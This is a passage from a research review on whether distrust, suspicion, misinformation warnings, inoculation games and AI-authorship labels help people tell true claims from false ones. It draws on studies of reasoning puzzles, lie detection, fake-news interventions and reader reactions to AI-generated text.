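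*Distrust and the positive test heuristic* (Mayo, Alfasi and Schwarz, 2014) reports two studies that used Wason's puzzle. In Study 2, the researchers asked 40 students to form an impression of a man's face, supposedly for a memory test. Half saw a trustworthy face and half saw an untrustworthy one with narrow eyes. The students then did the puzzle, which the researchers presented as a way to fill the time. They wrote down a guess and six test series before getting any feedback, then gave a final answer. The researchers excluded two students who had described the trustworthy face as deceptive.

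Of the 20 students who saw the untrustworthy face, 12 included at least one negative test, compared with 3 of the 18 who saw the trustworthy face. Six students in the distrust group (30%) found the correct rule, compared with one in the trust group (5.6%). This difference was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .052). Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to such small numbers, gives a p-value of about .09. The evidence that distrust changed how students tested their guesses is thus much stronger than the evidence that it helped them find the answer.

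Distrust did not make the students' first guesses more original. All 20 students in the distrust group began with "add 2" or "even numbers", while four in the trust group thought of something else. The distrustful students differed only when they tested their guesses. This is surprising if distrust immediately brings alternatives to mind, as the word experiments suggest.

Study 1 used a questionnaire to measure how much 347 members of an Israeli online panel trusted others in general. In the least trusting quarter, 69% used at least one negative test, compared with 49% of a high-trust quarter. The less trusting group did not find the rule significantly more often. Only 17% of people who used a negative test found the rule, compared with 1% of those who did not. Even if negative testing caused that whole gap, getting another 20% of people to do it would raise the share who find the rule by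 only about 3 percentage points. A comparison between two groups of about 90 people could easily miss such a small difference.

In Study 2, students distrusted a man in a photograph, who had nothing to do with the source of the task, and then examined a guess of their own. The result supports the idea of a general mindset and is hard to explain as vigilance towards other people's claims. But it is not direct evidence that people reason better about what a distrusted source tells them. The study also had no neutral face, so the difference may be due to trust instead of distrust, as with Priester and Petty's experiments.

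Wason's puzzle also favours distrust because the obvious guess is wrong. Mayo and colleagues acknowledge that distrust could cause errors in other tasks, for example by leading people to see meanings that nobody intended.

### Logical arguments from distrusted speakers

Two experiments by Copeland, Gunawan and Bies-Hernandez (2011), which Gierth and Bromme cite in support of vigilance, tested distrust of the person making the argument. Participants read facts from a fictional town survey and judged conclusions that two townspeople had drawn from them. In the first experiment, one speaker was honest and the other was a corrupt local official. In the second, one was a professor who worked with survey data and the other was a mechanic.

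The arguments were syllogisms, each with two statements and a conclusion. Half the conclusions were valid, meaning that they had to be true if the statements were. The others only seemed to follow. For example, if all racquetball players recycle and some recyclers do not cycle, it does not follow that some racquetball players do not cycle, because the recyclers who do not cycle may all be non-players.

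The table shows how often participants rejected each kind of conclusion. The values of d' and c are approximate because they come from group averages.

| Speaker | Invalid conclusions rejected | Valid conclusions rejected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 22% | 21% | 0.03 | 0.79 |
| Dishonest | 31% | 24% | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| Expert | 25% | 21% | 0.13 | 0.74 |
| Non-expert | 31% | 25% | 0.18 | 0.59 |

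In both experiments, participants caught significantly more invalid conclusions from the less credible speaker. They also rejected slightly more of that speaker's valid conclusions, but this difference was not statistically significant. Gierth and Bromme take the results to mean that people scrutinised the less credible speaker more thoroughly.

A shift of criterion, in which people accept fewer conclusions whether or not they are valid, explains the results about as well as better reasoning does. Participants were reliably less willing to accept conclusions from the less credible speakers, but not reliably better at telling valid conclusions from invalid ones. They judged 53% of the dishonest speaker's conclusions correctly and 51% of the honest speaker's, and 53% of the non-expert's and 52% of the expert's. Neither difference was significant. Acceptance fell more for invalid conclusions,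 which is weak evidence of better reasoning, but participants did little better than chance whoever was speaking.

Boucher (2014), in *Individual Differences Influence the Degree of Source Expertise Bias in Syllogistic Reasoning*, tested the effect of expertise again, with pictures of the speakers. According to Gierth and Bromme, the effect appeared only among participants who scored low on the cognitive reflection test, which measures how readily people engage in effortful reasoning. This resembles Priester and Petty's result for people low in need for cognition, and might likewise reflect extra scrutiny of doubtful speakers. But less reflective people may also rely more on the speaker's reputation when they cannot solve the problem.

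In *Belief vs. Logic*, Grežo (2024) found no effect of a speaker's authority on belief bias, the tendency to accept conclusions because they are believable and not because they follow logically. Some of the 404 Slovak adults in the study read arguments about racism from an ethnologist with a doctorate, and others read the same arguments from an unemployed blogger in a xenophobic organisation. All the groups showed a similar degree of belief bias.

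This result does not rule out greater scepticism or better reasoning. Grežo's score compares how well people tell valid from invalid conclusions when the conclusions are believable and when they are unbelievable. The score would not have changed if participants had rejected every kind of conclusion more often by the same amount, or if their logic had improved equally for believable and unbelievable conclusions.

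### A lobbyist and a misleading table

Gierth and Bromme's own experiment used statistical tables that people often misread. They illustrate the problem with an invented comparison of two drugs:

| Outcome | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Got better | 98 | 63 |
| Did not get better | 49 | 21 |

Drug B was more effective than drug A, because a larger share of its patients recovered. Of the 147 patients who took drug A, 98 (67%) got better, compared with 63 of the 84 (75%) who took drug B. Many people conclude that drug A is more effective because 98 is the largest number in the table. In earlier studies, only 30% to 40% of people read tables like this correctly, which is worse than guessing.

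Participants saw a similar table about chocolate milk and memory, along with an invented tweet interpreting it. The man tweeting was a university scientist, a health insurance spokesman or a lobbyist for a chocolate milk producer. In each role, he told some participants that the table favoured chocolate milk over plain milk and others that it favoured plain milk, and he was always wrong. Participants then chose which of the two interpretations was right.

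When the lobbyist promoted his company's product, about 54% of participants read the table correctly, against 33% when he argued against it. The odds of a correct reading (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were 2.31 times as high when he promoted it (p = .03). The direction of the claim made no significant difference for the scientist or the health insurance spokesman, although Gierth and Bromme had expected people to suspect the spokesman of exaggerating the harm of an unhealthy product. They speculate that participants saw no strong motive for him to mislead.

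Every claim in the experiment was false and participants had only two possible answers, so anyone who assumed the lobbyist was lying could get the right answer by contradicting him, without looking at the table. Because no claims were true, the experiment could not measure false alarms, and d' cannot be calculated.

The results for numeracy are evidence against this explanation. Contradicting a lobbyist requires no arithmetic, so if the explanation were right, less numerate participants should have benefited as much as anyone else. But the lobbyist's self-serving claim was associated with better answers mainly among more numerate participants. In Gierth and Bromme's statistical model, someone who answered five of six numeracy and reasoning questions correctly had about a 70% chance of reading the table correctly when the lobbyist promoted his product, and 39% when he argued against it. For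 someone with three correct answers, the chances were about 17% and 30%.

These estimates are imprecise because they come from only 107 people, and it is unclear why less numerate participants would do worse with the self-serving claim. More numerate people might also have been quicker to suspect the lobbyist. Still, the pattern is easier to explain if some participants worked through the table than if they all just contradicted him.

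The experiment also suggests that vigilance depends on the claim as well as the speaker. The lobbyist had the same job and employer in both versions, so a general reaction to distrusted people should have improved reasoning in both. Participants reasoned better only when his claim served his interests. The mindset account could still explain this if it was the self-serving claim that made people distrust him. Both accounts could also be true, since people might scrutinise suspect claims and become readier to consider alternatives in general.

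Many participants, however, paid little attention to who was speaking. Gierth and Bromme recruited 507 people, but only 293 (58%) remembered the man's profession, even though the survey took about ten minutes on average. They analysed only those 293. The people they excluded read the table correctly about as often. The reported effect therefore applies only to people who noticed and remembered the source, and a source's bad reputation cannot prompt anyone else to check.

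### Later evidence and Mayo's change of emphasis

In *Distrust Facilitates Analytical Reasoning*, Ruffieux and Oswald tried to induce a distrust mindset in students by repeatedly flashing the word "distrust" for 13 milliseconds, too briefly to be read consciously. In an experiment with 84 students, those shown the word accepted fewer believable but invalid syllogisms than a control group. They did not accept significantly fewer valid ones, and they took longer to answer. This is better evidence of discernment than the experiments with distrusted speakers provide, although here too the distrust was unrelated to the source of the arguments.

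In another experiment, Ruffieux and Oswald asked 60 students to judge one true and one falsified account of a dog bite. Of the students exposed to the word "distrust", 67% identified the false account, compared with 37% of the others. About 90% of both groups recognised the true one. Distrust seems to have helped students identify the false account without making them reject the true one, but with only one account of each kind, the result may be peculiar to those two.

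Distrust may also affect social and moral judgements. Posten and Mussweiler (2013), in *When Distrust Frees Your Mind*, found that it reduced stereotyping. The three studies in *Distrusting your moral compass* found that, in moral dilemmas, distrust strengthened both the wish to avoid causing harm and the competing wish to achieve the best overall outcome. These effects cancelled out in conventional measures of people's judgements, but participants felt more torn between their options.

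All these experiments test the idea of a distrust mindset on new tasks instead of repeating the original procedures. They make the general idea more plausible, but they cannot show whether the large effect among Mayo's 38 students is reliable.

Mayo has become more cautious about the benefits of distrust. In 2015 she argued that it blocks stereotyping, routine reasoning and the tendency to favour evidence for existing beliefs. In *Knowledge and Distrust May Go a Long Way* (2019), she described mental processes of spontaneous rejection that may protect people from disinformation. But in her review *Trust or distrust?* (2024), she warned that distrust can also encourage belief in disinformation.

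According to a Hebrew University summary of *Trust or distrust?* (2023), distrust can protect people from one false account but lead them to embrace another. This is a risk of the process that Mayo and her colleagues had described. A person who distrusts an official explanation may readily think of alternatives, but how easily they come to mind is no evidence that any of them is true. Mayo instead recommends what she calls a Cartesian mindset, in which people assess whether information is accurate before accepting or rejecting it.

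## Do suspicion and warnings make people better at telling true from false?

Lie detection experiments can directly test whether distrust improves judgement, because experimenters know who lied and can show people both liars and honest speakers. Participants typically watch short videos of strangers and say whether each one is telling the truth. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 24,483 people who made such judgements without special training or aids. Participants were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

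Participants recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies. Their sensitivity (d') was about 0.20, so they could barely tell lies from truths. Their response bias (c) was about 0.18, which reflects a tendency to judge messages true more often than false. Psychologists call this truth bias.

Truth bias is probably stronger outside the laboratory, where nobody has asked people to look for lies. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, argues that people normally accept what they hear without considering deception until something triggers suspicion. His favourite example is the research assistant who poses as another participant in an experiment. Real participants almost never suspect the assistant, so their accuracy at detecting this lie is close to zero. In Levine's truth-default theory, this habit serves people well because most communication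 is honest. It also lets the occasional liar succeed, so making people more suspicious might help.

### Is moderate suspicion best?

In a 1990 study, Levine, then a graduate student, and his professor, Steve McCornack, found that warning people about possible deception reduced their truth bias but did not eliminate it. They proposed that moderately suspicious people should judge best, because people with too little suspicion believe nearly everything and people with too much see lies everywhere.

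The rival hypothesis is that as people become more suspicious, they catch more lies but also disbelieve more truths. Their bias toward judging statements to be lies (c) would shift, with little change in their ability to tell lies from truths (d'). When half the statements are lies, the gains and losses in accuracy would roughly cancel. Stel and colleagues suggest that this may be why several early studies found no effect of suspicion, since combining the results for truths and lies can hide large changes in opposite directions.

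Kim and Levine (2011) tested whether suspicion lowers accuracy on truths and raises it on lies, or whether accuracy is highest at a moderate level of suspicion. They induced three levels of suspicion in 91 participants, who judged videotaped interviews in which people denied having cheated. The results fitted the first hypothesis better. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest advantage for moderate suspicion, and a 1999 study by Levine, Park and McCornack had found that moderately suspicious people were the most accurate at recognising truths. Levine nevertheless concludes that suspicion has both opposing effects and leaves average accuracy about the same.

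### Accuracy depends on how common lies are

Because people do better on truths than on lies, their overall accuracy depends on how many of each they see. Hee Sun Park and Levine expressed this in a formula, which Levine calls the Park-Levine probability model:

accuracy = (share of truths × accuracy on truths) + (share of lies × accuracy on lies)

Suppose a person recognises 67% of truths and 34% of lies. If half the statements she hears are true, her accuracy is (0.5 × 67%) + (0.5 × 34%), or 50.5%. If 90% are true, it is (0.9 × 67%) + (0.1 × 34%), or 63.7%. Her accuracy is higher in the second case because she believes most statements and more of them are true. In both cases she can barely tell lies from truths, since she rejects 34% of lies and 33% of truths, which gives a d' of about 0.03.

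Suppose a warning makes her more suspicious, so that she recognises 44% of lies but 57% of truths. Her accuracy is still 50.5% when half the statements are true. When 90% are true, it falls from 63.7% to 55.7%, and when 10% are true, it rises from 37.3% to 45.3%. If suspicion raises accuracy on lies by as much as it lowers accuracy on truths, it improves overall accuracy only when most statements are lies.

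Experiments support the prediction that accuracy rises steadily with the share of honest messages. In *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, Levine, Clare and colleagues varied that share in three experiments with 568 participants in total. All three showed the predicted rise, whether the judges took part in the conversation or only watched it.

The communication researcher Judee Burgoon criticized the Park-Levine model in 2015. *Base Rates, Deception Detection, and Deception Theory*, a reply to her criticism, traces the disagreement to whether listeners are sensitive to deceit. Listeners are sensitive to it in Burgoon's interpersonal deception theory, but the Park-Levine model treats them as insensitive because of truth bias. The model's formula is a weighted average, so the dispute is over which values to put into it. A listener who notices several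 lies in a conversation may become more suspicious, and her accuracy on truths and on lies would then change along with the share of lies.

Most lie-detection experiments use equal numbers of truths and lies, a practice that *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) calls ubiquitous. This makes suspicion look harmless, because the extra lies people catch offset the extra truths they disbelieve.

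### Inducing distrust by squinting

The experiments on warnings concern suspicion, but distrust, a settled expectation of dishonesty, might work differently. Stel and colleagues tried to induce distrust without mentioning deception. They told students that the study was about the effect of an extra task, and asked them to narrow their eyes or open them wide while watching videos. Earlier research had associated narrowed eyes with distrust and wide eyes with trust.

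In the first study, 93 students watched eight videos of people denying that they had stolen $100. Half of the speakers were lying. The students rated how deceptive each speaker seemed, on a scale from 1 to 7. Students with wide eyes rated liars as more deceptive than truth-tellers, with averages of 4.22 and 3.27, while those who squinted rated truth-tellers as more deceptive, at 4.15 compared with 3.27 for liars.

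In the second study, 54 students each watched one silent clip while squinting, with wide eyes, or without instructions about their eyes. Squinting students gave truth-tellers an average rating of 5.31, compared with 3.63 from students without instructions and 2.89 from those with wide eyes. The instructions made no significant difference to ratings of liars. When asked for their reasons, squinting students mentioned more false signs of lying, such as smiling or looking away, when the speaker had told the truth. Stel and colleagues concluded that distrust makes people deliberate, which leads them to rely on mistaken beliefs about how liars behave.

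Squinting is a doubtful way to create distrust. In a pilot with 24 people, it lowered trust in pictured strangers from 4.64 to 3.90 on a seven-point scale. But in the first study, squinting did not make students rate the speakers as more deceptive overall, which distrust presumably should have done. Averaged over liars and truth-tellers, both groups' ratings were about 3.7. The second study was also very small, with about nine students for each combination of eye instruction and honest or lying speaker.

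Levine agrees that distrust makes people worse at recognising honest messages, but he doubts the explanation. Smiling and looking away are useless signs of lying, so someone who relies on them should do about as well as chance. The squinting students did far worse. People in such experiments usually rate liars as more deceptive than truth-tellers by about 0.4 standard deviations, whereas the squinting students in the second study rated liars as less deceptive by 2.09 standard deviations. Levine also says that even training people to look for the wrong signs does not push their accuracy below chance.

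He suspects that the few speakers in the videos were unusual, since a small sample can easily include too many awkward honest people or smooth liars. That could explain results below chance, but not why students with wide eyes did well on the same eight videos in the first study. The finding that distrust makes people worse at recognizing truths fits the research on suspicion. The claim that it makes people mistake liars for truth-tellers and vice versa needs testing with many more speakers and a more convincing way of inducing distrust.

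### Trusting people and suspicious investigators

People who are distrustful by temperament don't seem to be better at detecting lies either. In a study by Carter and Weber (2010), described by Stel and colleagues, participants watched eight videos of simulated job interviews, four completely truthful and four containing lies. Participants who generally trusted others detected deceit better than those who generally distrusted them.

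One explanation, which goes back to the psychologist Toshio Yamagishi, is that distrustful people avoid situations in which someone might deceive them, so they have fewer chances to learn what deceit looks like. Being good at spotting liars could also make people more trusting, because they run less risk of being deceived. Carter and Weber measured trust as a personality trait instead of changing it, so their result cannot show that making people more trusting would improve their judgement.

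Practice does not seem to make police investigators much better at detecting lies. Meissner and Kassin (2002) used signal detection theory to compare investigators and people trained in lie detection with untrained people. They found that experience and training made people more inclined to judge a suspect deceptive but no better at telling liars from truth-tellers, a pattern they called investigator bias.

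Given Yamagishi's explanation, one would expect investigators to become skilled at telling true from false. They don't, probably because they seldom find out for certain whether they judged a suspect correctly. An investigator who wrongly disbelieves an honest person may never learn of the mistake, particularly if her suspicion affects how the case turns out.

### Overruling an AI lie detector

Truth bias can also lead people to reject good advice about who is lying. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked 373 participants to judge written accounts of events such as surgery or a car accident. Each account came with a verdict and a confidence level from an invented AI lie detector. The detector was right 89% of the time for some participants and only 54% for others.

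Participants departed much further from the detector's verdict when it classed an account as a lie than when it classed one as true. On a scale from 0 (certainly a lie) to 100 (certainly true), they rated the supposed lies an average of 19 points closer to true than the detector had, but rated the supposedly true accounts only 5 points closer to a lie. The higher the detector's confidence that an account was a lie, the further participants departed from its verdict.

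The scale may explain part of the pattern with confidence, because a very confident verdict lies near one end and leaves more room to move away from it. The scale cannot explain why participants resisted accusations so much more than verdicts of honesty. Loconte and colleagues point to the social cost of calling someone a liar, truth bias, and participants' overconfidence in their own ability.

Participants who saw the accurate detector's verdicts were worse at telling truths from lies than the detector was alone. Loconte and colleagues measured discernment as the chance that a randomly chosen truth gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen lie, so 0.50 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The accurate detector scored 0.90, while participants who saw its verdicts scored 0.76. With the poor detector, participants scored 0.57 and the detector scored 0.54, a difference that was not statistically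 significant. In an earlier experiment by Kleinberg and Verschuere (2021), accuracy also fell, to chance level, when people could overrule or adjust a system that was right 69% of the time.

When participants in these experiments doubted the AI's accusations, they believed the people it accused. General distrust of machines would not explain this, since participants accepted most of the detector's judgments that a speaker was truthful. The effect of distrusting a source therefore depends on what the reader believes instead. For example, a reader who rejects an AI system's warning about a colleague's figures may simply accept the figures without checking them.

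### People already doubt true news

Unlike in ordinary conversation, people are often wary of news from the start. Pfänder and Altay, in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined experiments in which 194,438 participants from 40 countries rated the accuracy of true news and of news that fact-checkers had found to be false. Participants rated true news as more accurate than false news by an average of 1.12 standard deviations, a large difference, and did so in 298 of 303 comparisons.

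To see whether people erred more by doubting true news or by believing false news, Pfänder and Altay measured how far ratings fell from the ideal. In their example, people rate news on a scale from 0 (inaccurate) to 1 (accurate). If they give true news an average of 0.60 and false news an average of 0.36, they are off by 0.40 on true news and 0.36 on false news, so they err slightly more by doubting. Across the experiments, the error on true news was larger by an average of 0.32 standard deviations, which is the opposite of truth bias.

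This scepticism depended heavily on politics. It averaged 0.58 for news that went against people's political side and −0.20 (not significantly different from zero) for news that suited their side. Discernment was about the same in both cases, so the difference looks like the myside bias that Gawronski and colleagues described.

Pfänder and Altay suggest that news contains better clues than a liar's face does. False stories tend to be more sensational and more politically slanted, and the outlets that people trust least publish more false news. But the results may overstate people's ability, because fact-checkers choose which stories to check, and the experiments would not include a plausible false story that nobody has checked.

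If most of the news people see is true, the Park-Levine formula implies that even a small increase in doubt can lower their overall accuracy. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham argue that doubting the truth can do more harm than believing a falsehood, and compare rejecting good evidence for COVID-19 vaccines with believing that 5G towers cause the disease. They also cite an experiment by Clayton and colleagues (2020) in which a general warning about misleading information on social media lowered belief in both true and false headlines.

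### Games that teach people to spot fake news

Psychological inoculation is meant to help people decide which stories are false, which a general warning does not do. Its designers warn people that someone may try to manipulate them, then show them weakened examples of manipulation and explain how to recognise it. In the online game *Bad News*, for example, players run a fictional fake-news business. Over six levels they learn to use techniques such as conspiracy theories, emotional language and impersonation. The designers hope that players will later recognise these techniques in real posts.

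Early studies of such games typically compared average ratings of news before and after play. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed five studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*, using receiver operating characteristic curves, which make fuller use of people's ratings. If someone rates headlines on a seven-point scale, a researcher can calculate the shares of true and false headlines she would accept if she accepted only those rated 7, then those rated 6 or 7, and so on. Each cut-off gives one point on the curve. A game that only makes players stricter moves them along the same curve, while one that improves discernment shifts the whole curve.

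In the studies with comparable true and false headlines, players did not get better at telling them apart, but became more likely to call any headline false. A player who has learned that emotional language is a sign of manipulation might well feel more alert, and then reject an accurate report of an earthquake because it is distressing.

The games' defenders responded by adding feedback. *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* (Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, 2024) reports six experiments with *Bad News* and another game, *Harmony Square*. In the first experiment, participants in the feedback group played the game, then rated headlines and identified the manipulation technique, if any, in each one. They then learned whether each headline was real, whether their rating was correct and which technique the headline used.

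Feedback made participants better at telling true from false in all six experiments. In the first two, which involved 512 people, participants who received feedback were better a week later at recognising both true and false items than those who had only played the game. In the other four, the improvement came mainly from more accurate judgements of real news. A signal detection analysis confirmed the results.

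The first two experiments are the stronger evidence, because Leder and colleagues randomly assigned participants to play with or without feedback. In the other four, they compared people who played at different times, so the groups could have differed in other ways. All six experiments compared the game with feedback to the game alone, so they show that feedback improved the game, but people might have learned as much from the feedback exercise without playing.

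### Tips, fact-checks and lost belief in the truth

More familiar measures against misinformation can also make people doubt true claims. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants either saw one of these on a realistic social media site or were in a control group, and then rated several true and false claims.

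Hoes and colleagues also tested a revised version of each measure, which they hoped would cause less general doubt. The revised fact-check focused on the claim instead of blaming the politician or outlet behind it. The revised tips taught people to spot biased news instead of fake news, and the revised news coverage explained that misinformation is less widespread than people often think.

Nearly all the measures, old and new, lowered belief in true claims as well as false ones. The effects were clearest in the United States and Poland. In Hong Kong they were in similar directions but mostly not statistically significant. The failure of the revised versions is discouraging because Hoes and colleagues had designed them to avoid lowering belief in true claims.

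Hoes and colleagues mainly compared average ratings, so it is hard to say exactly how much discernment changed. Researchers often measure discernment by subtracting people's ratings of false news from their ratings of true news. *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?* (2024), the published plan for a new analysis, warns that this measure is biased. The same problem arises when readers simply accept or reject claims. A reader who rejects 50% of false claims and 20% of true ones has a d' of 0.84, and the difference is 30 percentage points. If she becomes strict enough to reject 95% of false claims but her d' stays the same, she will reject about 79% of true ones. The difference falls to 16 points, although she is as good at telling true from false as before.

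### Conflicting reanalyses

Two large reanalyses have used signal detection theory to test whether inoculation works, and their results conflict. One of them, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), covered 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. It found that both games and videos improved discernment without making participants more sceptical in general.

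*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* combined data on 30,530 people from 30 experiments that tested several kinds of intervention. Inoculation and media literacy training made people stricter about what they accepted as true, but did not improve their ability to tell true from false. Reminders to think about accuracy had no significant effect on either strictness or the ability to tell true from false.

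Simchon and colleagues had far more data on inoculation than *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*. According to that paper's supplement, its main comparison included only 729 people who had received inoculation, and a later, extended one included 2,711. The paper's null result for feedback is based on 57 people, so it is very weak evidence against Leder and colleagues. The researchers also excluded people who had chosen the midpoint of a rating scale, and lost about 28% of participants overall. People who are unsure about a headline are most likely to choose the midpoint, and a warning may affect them most.

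The data behind the favourable result are less independent, because all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group, as the psychologist Tom Stafford points out in *Helping people spot misinformation*. If the experiments share a flaw, adding more of them does not remove it. For instance, if the false headlines contained unusually obvious signs of manipulation, people could learn to recognise those signs without getting better at judging the news they see elsewhere.

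The mix of headlines can also affect how sceptical people appear. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, suggests that some of the general scepticism in these studies may come from their design, such as the use of too many false items. Participants who notice that most headlines are false have good reason to reject more of them. Their added scepticism may look like an undesirable side effect but be a sensible response to the experiment, although it would serve them poorly outside it.

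Pfänder and Altay are working on another reanalysis, which covers warning labels, literacy tips and other interventions. In *Belief in & interventions against misinformation* (June 2025), they still considered it unclear whether such interventions improve discernment or only make people more sceptical. The best current guess is that inoculation improves discernment for headlines like those used to test it, but it is much less certain that it does so for ordinary news.

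### What people need besides doubt

People who are warned that some of what they see is false still have to work out which part. In *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail*, Hartwig and Bond (2011) found that people fail to spot liars mainly because liars and truth-tellers behave so similarly, and less because observers rely on the wrong signs. When judging someone on video, even a suspicious observer cannot use information that the video does not contain. Hartwig and Bond therefore concluded that making liars and truth-tellers behave more differently would help more than teaching observers which signs are valid.

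An interviewer can choose questions that are easier for an honest person to answer than for a liar. Loconte and colleagues report that accuracy in telling truth from lies can reach about 70% with such interviewing methods, with structured ways of analysing statements, or with a simple rule such as judging how detailed an account is.

Outside the laboratory, people rarely catch liars by watching their faces. *Putting the Detective Work in Lie Detection* (Social Science Space, 2015) describes Levine's alternative, active deception detection, which draws on motives, evidence and confessions. Levine expects careful thought to improve accuracy when people know enough about the situation to judge whether a statement is plausible, or can compare it with facts. Without either, he expects them to stay close to chance however hard they think. If he is right, suspicion is useful mainly when it leads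 people to look for evidence.

News headlines contain more information than silent videos do, and the feedback experiments suggest that people can learn to use it better. Players of a game about manipulation mostly learn what to reject. Players who get feedback also learn when they have rejected something true. Investigators seldom find this out, and a warning cannot provide that information. This would explain why much of the improvement in the feedback experiments came from better judgments of real news.

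People may also fail to use abilities they already have. In the analysis of 30 experiments, financial incentives were the only intervention that clearly improved discernment without making people stricter. The incentives gave participants no new information about the headlines, so some of them must have been able to judge better than they usually bothered to. A warning can also make people try harder, but mostly to avoid being fooled, which they can do by rejecting everything. If they are paid for correct answers, though, they lose money when they reject a true headline.

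## Are readers' judgements more accurate when they are told that AI wrote a text?

A notice that AI wrote a text is vaguer than the warnings in most misinformation experiments. It names the source without alleging that anything is wrong, so readers must work out what it implies about the content. Such notices are becoming common because governments require them. *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, describes a Chinese rule of September 2025 that covers AI-generated text, audio, images and video, and a similar requirement for publicly available media in the European Union's AI Act.

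One hope behind these rules is that source labels will make people read more critically, and not just lead to blanket scepticism.

### The first large experiments

Early results suggested that an AI label makes readers more sceptical of true and false headlines alike. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. For the first, in 2023, they took eight true headlines from mainstream news outlets and eight false ones from fact-checking sites, and had ChatGPT write a second version of each. Half of the participants rated how accurate the headlines were, and the other half rated how likely they would be to share them.

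A label saying that AI had generated a headline lowered these ratings by 2.66 percentage points. The drop was similar for true and false headlines, and for headlines written by people and by ChatGPT. A label reading "False" lowered ratings by 9.33 points, so participants did not take the AI label to mean that a story was untrue.

Participants' reaction had little to do with the quality of ChatGPT's headlines. When no headlines were labelled, they rated ChatGPT's as slightly more accurate than the human-written originals.

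In the second experiment, the reaction depended on how much of the work readers assumed AI had done. Some participants read that AI had only improved the style of the text, some that it had written a first draft, and some that it had chosen the topic and written the whole article. The label lowered ratings only among people who read that AI had done everything and people who got no explanation. Readers who see a bare label apparently assume that no human supervised the story. A little doubt about such a story is reasonable, but it does not help readers identify false headlines.

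### A labelled article about basic income

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, replicated the drop in belief with a more representative sample. In mid-2024, their experiment drew 3,861 participants from a panel recruited from randomly chosen British addresses, whereas many labelling experiments rely on people who sign up for paid online surveys.

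In a study by Wang and colleagues, participants read an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. The article was laid out like a BBC News page, and for half of the participants it ended with a notice that ChatGPT had generated it. The notice lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale and interest in learning more about the policy by 0.096 points on a four-point scale. It did not significantly change support for the policy or general concern about online misinformation. The researchers suggest that support for a policy depends on more stable political views, which a notice on one article is unlikely to change.

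The experiment cannot show whether the label made readers' judgements more accurate, because no version of the article was inaccurate. The label also came at the end, so most people had presumably finished reading by the time they saw it, as with *Pravda*'s name in the Yale experiment.

Half of the participants first read a short, neutral explanation of generative AI. The label's effect on perceived accuracy was 0.16 points smaller for them, which implies a drop of about 0.08 points with the explanation and 0.24 without it. Unfamiliarity may therefore have caused much of the distrust. In the group that got the explanation, 53% said they had heard little or nothing about generative AI or were not sure whether they had, so the same label might well have less effect now.

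Two studies presented at a journalism conference in 2025 tested when readers should be told that AI was involved. *Perceptions of AI-generated news* (2025) gives preliminary results from 997 people. An AI byline at the start made no significant difference to an article's credibility, but revealing concealed AI use afterwards lowered it. *The disclosure dilemma* (2025) reports an experiment on public health messages with 1,500 people, in which disclosure at the start reduced credibility. Those readers also retained 17% less of the information than other readers, which suggests that distrust did not make them read more closely. They may have paid less attention because they thought the text was less worth reading.

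### Fallacies in online comments

Logical fallacies, or errors of reasoning, are a better test of scrutiny because a careful reader can find them without outside knowledge. In January 2026, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues asked 505 American adults to judge 32 comments on news stories for *Label Over Logic?* (2026). Half of the comments contained a fallacy. One of these argued that fear of snakes had long saved lives in Nepal, so people should stick to the tradition.

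Before starting, four groups of participants were each told that all the comments came from a different source: a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance, or an AI with human assistance. A fifth group was told nothing about the source. All five groups rated comments from the same pool on how logical they were, from 1 to 5.

| Label | Sound comments | Fallacious comments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
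| Human | 3.77 | 3.35 | 0.42 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.86 | 3.37 | 0.49 |
| AI with human assistance | 3.88 | 2.59 | 1.29 |
| AI | 3.81 | 2.53 | 1.28 |
| No label | 3.87 | 2.40 | 1.47 |

Readers who thought an AI had written the comments were much better at telling sound ones from fallacious ones than readers who thought a human had written them. Every group rated the sound comments about equally, whereas general scepticism would have lowered the ratings of sound and fallacious comments alike.

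However, readers were no more accurate with an AI label than with no label. Fallacious comments scored slightly higher with the AI label, but the difference was not significant (p = .518). The AI and human labels led to different ratings because the human label made readers more lenient towards bad arguments. Without the unlabelled group, Nahar and colleagues might have concluded that distrust of AI improves judgement. The result looks more like Priester and Petty's finding that some people stop scrutinising a message when they think its source is honest.

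Every comment in the experiment was written by a human with AI assistance. Readers who were told this were among the worst at noticing fallacies. They were also about as confident in their ratings as the other readers, so they had little reason to suspect that they were missing anything.

The time people took fits this account. Participants whose label put a human first spent an average of 25 minutes and 5 seconds on the comments, compared with 28 minutes and 17 seconds for everyone else. This is weak evidence about the AI label, because the longer average includes people who saw no label, and we don't know what participants did with the extra three minutes. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, a laboratory study by Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), labels led 30 people viewing faces to make more but shorter fixations without looking for longer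 overall.

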